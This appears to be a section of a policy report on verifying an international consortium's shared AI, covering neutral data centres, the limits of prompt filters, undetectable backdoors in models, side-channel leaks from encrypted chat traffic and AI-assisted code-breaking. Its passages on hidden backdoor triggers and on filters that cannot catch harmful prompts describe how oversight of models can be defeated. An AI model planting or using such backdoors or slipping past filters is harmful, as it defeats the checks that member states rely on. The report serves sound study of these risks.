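All the enclave designs leave the machines with A. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a draft proposal for rivals such as the United States and China, considers such states unlikely to trust commercial enclaves. In its design, devices on the network cables record what the AI chips do. The state that owns the chips keeps the records and gives the other side only their hashes. The other side can later demand a random sample of the records, which goes into a secure evaluation environment that reports only what both agreed to disclose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) similarly suggests logging chip activity and repeating a fraction of it on hardware that both sides trust.

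Both ideas need a place where rivals can trust the machines. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build, guard and monitor together, preferably in a state that isn't closely aligned with any of them. Normally, nothing would enter or leave without everyone's consent. The data centre's gateways could also encrypt all outgoing data with a key from each party, so that nobody could use a stolen copy of the weights without all the parties' keys.

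A site like this could start by doing only inspections. The specialist who reads a disputed query could work there and send out a single bit, meaning "broke the rule" or "didn't". Harack and colleagues consider restricting such specialists afterwards, from a ban of some years on working for any state or major AI company to, in extreme cases, years of living in isolation.

The consortium could also move the shared model to the neutral site. A would then lose its physical access to the machines, and any member that left the agreement would lose its share of them. The host state could still seize the building by force, so Harack and colleagues expect that each side might want the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory on its own. Any of the five members could then end the service for everyone, so the consortium would need backup copies of the weights, encrypted under the split key, in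 more than one country.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that states still have to build small computing clusters that several parties can physically secure. They recommend using these clusters alongside methods that don't depend on the same hardware, such as staff interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence work. Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral data centre could begin immediately, but they know of no public solution to its main security problems and expect joint verification to make those problems harder.

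## What can the whole system still not verify or guarantee?

Suppose the consortium builds the split-key enclave and everything works as designed. A never breaks into the chip, every query reaches the log, and the inspectors can tell false alarms from true ones. The other members then have good evidence that C's query passed the filter and that the agreed model answered it. They still don't know why C asked or what it will do with the answer. C doesn't know whether the answer is true or how long its query will stay secret.

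### What a question is for

C's transport ministry asked how soon its main harbour could reopen after an earthquake. If the question were about A's harbour, the answer could help a relief agency, or a navy that wants to keep the harbour shut. A zero-knowledge proof shows that an agreed checker accepted a text, and an attestation shows which checker ran. Neither can establish C's purpose, because the purpose isn't in the text. The members could require C to sign a statement of purpose with each query, but the signature would prove only that C made the statement.

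The weapons rule bans subjects rather than purposes, which gives a filter something it can look for. But a weapons programme is mostly ordinary engineering, such as pumps, welding and power supplies. Software that reads a member's queries together may notice a pattern if they reveal enough of it. If C's own engineers handle the revealing parts themselves, the remaining queries look like any factory's, and even a perfect filter would have no reason to block them.

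### Filters that are weaker than the model

A filter can also miss a harmful request that is in the text. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some language models can't be made safe by any prompt filter that is much weaker than the model. More exactly, for any varied enough source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful answers, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompts apart.

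The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers. One candidate is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. For example, squaring 2 ten times modulo 55 gives 16, and someone who doesn't know the two primes has to do all ten squarings. The puzzle's maker knows that 55 = 5 · 11, and can use this to work out that the powers of 2 modulo 55 repeat whenever the exponent grows by 20. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With enough squarings, the puzzle takes too long for a fast filter to solve, but not for a slow and powerful model.

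The theorem proves only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues built theirs for the proof and admit that it behaves in a contrived way. They respond that theoretical weaknesses have become real ones before, citing the 2016 theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum contract through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case. The result doesn't show that the consortium's model is like this, or that a filter will miss any particular share of real attacks. It also assumes that the filter can't examine the model's weights. For now, the ordinary mistakes of filters like Llama Guard are probably a bigger problem for the consortium.

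Two further theorems rule out even strong filters that run in a practical amount of time, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. This would matter if one member had trained the model. Another theorem covers filters that check the model's answers for harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. These filters may fail even if they have more computing power than the model.

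These results favour the enclave over the other designs. With zero-knowledge proofs or FHE, checking is so slow that the filter has to be small, and therefore much weaker than the model. An enclave could run a filter as large as the model, with roughly twice the computation, and the prompt theorem that relies on time-lock puzzles would then no longer apply. Ball and colleagues object that the members would then have to ask whether they can trust the filter. They conclude that safety has to come from inside the model.

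### Once C has the answer

Once C decrypts an answer, it has ordinary text that it can pass to a weapons laboratory or a state outside the consortium, and none of the tools will record this. The log can show that C received an answer on a certain day, but not who read it.

A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, might help trace a leaked answer. But Ball and colleagues note that researchers don't yet have a watermark that provably survives editing, and anyone free to rewrite a text completely can remove the pattern. Even a perfect watermark would only identify the model that wrote the text, not show what C built with the information.

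The tools also don't cover questions that C puts to another AI. C could use an open model at home for anything that the shared AI's filter would refuse. The quota, the filter and the inspections limit only what members do with the shared AI, so they are most useful if it can do things that no other AI available to C can do. To find out about C's use of other AIs, the other members would need on-site inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

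### A proven answer can be wrong

A proof of inference shows which model answered but doesn't show whether the answer is true. If the model predicts that the harbour will reopen in three weeks and it takes three months, the proof is still valid. C has to check important answers in the usual ways, by asking engineers or comparing the answers with other evidence.

C also has to worry about backdoors, hidden behaviour that someone who knows a secret can trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a program to judge loan applications. The program does well on the bank's tests, but the company can secretly tell customers how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the program approves the loan.

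How well a trainer can hide such a backdoor depends on what the bank can inspect. If the bank can only run the program and see its results, the trainer can add a hidden check for a digital signature to any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered programs give different results. This assumes only that secure digital signatures exist.

Hiding a backdoor is harder if the bank can read all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did it for two simple kinds of neural network, neither of which is a language model. The trainer uses the agreed method and data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient test can then tell the network from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. For one kind of network, the problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points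 in many dimensions. For the other, the problem is to find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a random graph.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the earlier result by hiding backdoors in networks with many layers so well that even unlimited computing power hardly helps to detect them. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. However, the first layer has to be a fixed random compression of the input, which language models don't normally have. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner no real advantage, because an attacker without the key can do better.

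*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common way of planting backdoors can't hide them this well. The attacker adds examples containing the trigger to the training data and labels them with the response it wants. If the model can learn the trigger from these examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and defender either both succeeded or both failed. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, which C may never see. The result also doesn't cover a trainer who tampers with the random numbers or writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

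The members could supply the random numbers themselves and demand a proof that the trainer used them. If each member contributes some, one honest member is enough to make the numbers unpredictable. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this remedy, but warn that proving a training run takes considerably more work than the run itself. The remedy also works only when the members know exactly how they want the model trained. If they rely on the trainer's expertise to choose the method, the proof doesn't show that the trainer chose honestly. Further training by the members might not remove the signature-based backdoors, which can survive it.

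Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that one can sometimes cancel a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor or having access to the weights. This depends on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure, and I doubt that answers to questions about harbours and treaties have one.

The cryptographic backdoors are of limited use for deceiving C, because somebody has to put the trigger into the input and C writes its own queries. A could try to get the trigger into a document that C will attach, or choose a trigger that C is likely to use anyway, such as the name of its navy. C's engineers could find an obvious trigger of this kind by testing. A backdoor in the weapons filter, such as the odd phrase mentioned earlier, would be more useful to A.

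### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption doesn't hide the size or timing of a message. Chat services usually send an answer a few words at a time, so an eavesdropper sees a long series of small packets. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether these packets reveal the subject of a conversation. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, along with thousands of unrelated questions, and trained software to recognise the money laundering questions from the encrypted traffic.

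For 17 of the models, the software scored over 98% on a measure where 100% means finding every target without a false alarm. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the subject, the software could still pick out 5 to 20% of these conversations without false alarms for many models. They extrapolated this from a much smaller test, and real traffic is messier.

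Traffic can reveal the type of task even when the subject isn't known in advance. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten fairly small open models (*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, 2026). Their software identified the model from the encrypted traffic with 97.7% accuracy. From the response traffic alone, it could tell which of six kinds of prompt, such as code or summaries, the user had sent 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. For teams of AI agents, it distinguished ten kinds of task with about 85% accuracy, or 66.5 to 78% when it could see only one agent's traffic. The attacker had to know the possible categories and have labelled examples of each, which A could easily produce because it runs the model.

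Another leak comes from the cache, where a server keeps work it can reuse. If two prompts start with the same text, the answer to the second starts sooner. B could send the beginning of a report and see whether the answer starts unusually fast, which would suggest that another member had recently sent the same report. The engineer who criticised the proposal by Crapis and Buterin mentions a flaw of this kind in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Before the developers fixed it, eight shared tokens were enough to detect a match almost perfectly.

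*Mirage* (2026) hides such matches by delaying the whole answer, as if the server had nothing to reuse. Adding only the average delay would leave detectable differences, so the system uses longer delays. The consortium could avoid the problem by giving each member a separate cache, but some work would then be repeated.

The defences against packet analysis vary greatly in overhead. The figures from McDonald and Bar Or are for models on which the defences worked relatively badly. The other figures come from *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, in which Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to recognise which of 50 medical questions a user had asked.

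| Defence | Tested by | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending five tokens at a time | McDonald and Bar Or | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% | Words arrive in bursts |
| Adding fake packets | McDonald and Bar Or | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Random padding | McDonald and Bar Or | Score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | Some extra data with each token |
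| Random padding | Wei and colleagues | Accuracy falls by 70% | Up to 8.7 times the data per packet |
| Padding to a fixed size | Wei and colleagues | Accuracy falls by 98% | 230 times the data per packet |

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that systems built for efficiency will always leak information through side channels. It cites a 2014 proof that hiding which website someone visits, out of a known set, requires at least a certain amount of extra bandwidth.

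The consortium can pad its answers much more heavily than a chat company can. Padding 500 10-kilobyte answers a day to 230 times their size would produce about 1.15 gigabytes of daily traffic. The consortium could also send each answer as a single block of fixed size, so nobody would see individual tokens.

Delay would be a bigger drawback. To hide when it asks questions, C would have to send one message every 14.4 minutes, day and night, using dummy messages when it had nothing to ask. Every answer would have to take as long as the slowest one allowed. The model would have to process the dummy messages too, as with the dummy log entries. An AI agent that needed 20 answers in a row would take almost five hours to get them.

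None of this helps when somebody is allowed to read the query, like the specialist who examines a disputed one. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match anonymous conversations with earlier ones by the same people. They identified at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of about 30 programmers, but for at most about 10% of people in much larger groups of ordinary chatbot users. With the same settings, the method also wrongly matched up to 10% of people whose earlier conversations it did not have. Software that rewrote the prompts to disguise their authors made almost no difference. In a group of five, a query's topic alone would often identify C to the specialist, even with C's signature still sealed.

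### Keeping a query secret for decades

A question about weak points in C's coastal defences may stay sensitive for as long as the defences stand. In 2026, AI systems made it harder to predict how long encryption will protect the traffic that A records today.

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses. Exploiting the symmetry reduced the expected work of finding a key for HAWK-256, a small version, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher who guided it wasn't an expert on lattice cryptography. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement,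 according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

The attack is specific to HAWK, and larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break. Anthropic says the attack doesn't affect lattice cryptography in general. A broken signature scheme also does less damage to C's privacy than broken encryption, because it lets an attacker forge new messages but not read old ones. The members can sign the log again with a better scheme before the old one fails, but they can't re-encrypt the copies that A has already made.

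The other result concerns RSA, an older system that is secure only while nobody can factor a large number into its two primes. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which Weis found with Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running the whole time. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs and didn't need a new mathematical method. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported further progress against 1,024-bit keys, which are obsolete but still in use.

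*Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key with the best published method would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896. That would be about a trillion GPU-years. A better method or a large quantum computer could make this estimate irrelevant.

The consortium's tools rely on several different assumptions:

| Tool | What its secrecy or security relies on | What the 2026 results change |
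|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing and two-server PIR | The holders or servers not colluding | Nothing |
| FHE and single-server PIR | Learning with errors, a lattice problem | The HAWK attack doesn't carry over; cryptographers have begun to assess later findings about lattices |
| The shared key for opening old queries, as in the earlier example | Nobody being able to undo powers modulo a large prime | Nothing from HAWK or RSA-896, but a large quantum computer would break it |
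| RSA keys and signatures | The difficulty of factoring | 896 bits are no longer safe and 1,024 are cheaper to attack; 2,048 remain out of reach |
| AES, the usual cipher for long texts | No shortcut to finding the key | Claude found a faster but still impractical attack on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds; the full cipher is unbroken |

The later findings in the table come from Anthropic. In late November, after weeks of rumours that AI companies had found ways to break encryption, 21 cryptographers formed a panel to advise on disclosing such discoveries. Its first statement initially assessed Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that the breakthrough he knew about posed no "imminent danger" to systems in use. C needs a stronger assurance, because an attack that becomes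 practical in 2045 would expose a query C sends today.

C could encrypt each query with two schemes that rely on different assumptions, so that an attacker would have to break both. C could protect the sealed copies without such assumptions by splitting each copy into shares for five custodians and adding random digits to each share. A courier would deliver these digits in advance, and C would never reuse them. At 100 queries of 10 kilobytes a day, each custodian would need 365 megabytes of random digits a year, which fits on a memory stick. The custodians could still collude. C also has to send the query to the enclave, and A can record that message too.

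### If the shared AI can break codes

A model powerful enough to be worth sharing may also be good at finding flaws in encryption. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models tested on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between 6 and 12 schemes at full strength.

B could therefore ask the shared AI to look for a weakness in the encryption that protects C's queries. The quota would slow this down. Claude wrote about a billion tokens while developing its attack on the shortened version of AES. At 20,000 tokens per query, one member would need 500 days to generate that many. But the HAWK attack took only 60 hours, and better models may need less work.

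Adding code-breaking to the list of forbidden subjects would also hinder C, which would need to ask almost the same questions as an attacker to check that its own queries were safe. A filter can't distinguish a member who wants to repair a flaw from one who wants to exploit it. It might be better for the members to study the consortium's encryption together, with a separate query allowance and with results sent to all five at once. They would also need people to check the results. Claude took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it.

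Joint research wouldn't stop a member from searching for flaws on its own. If B found one first, the system would keep that discovery as secret as any other answer, and B could read C's recorded queries without C ever finding out.
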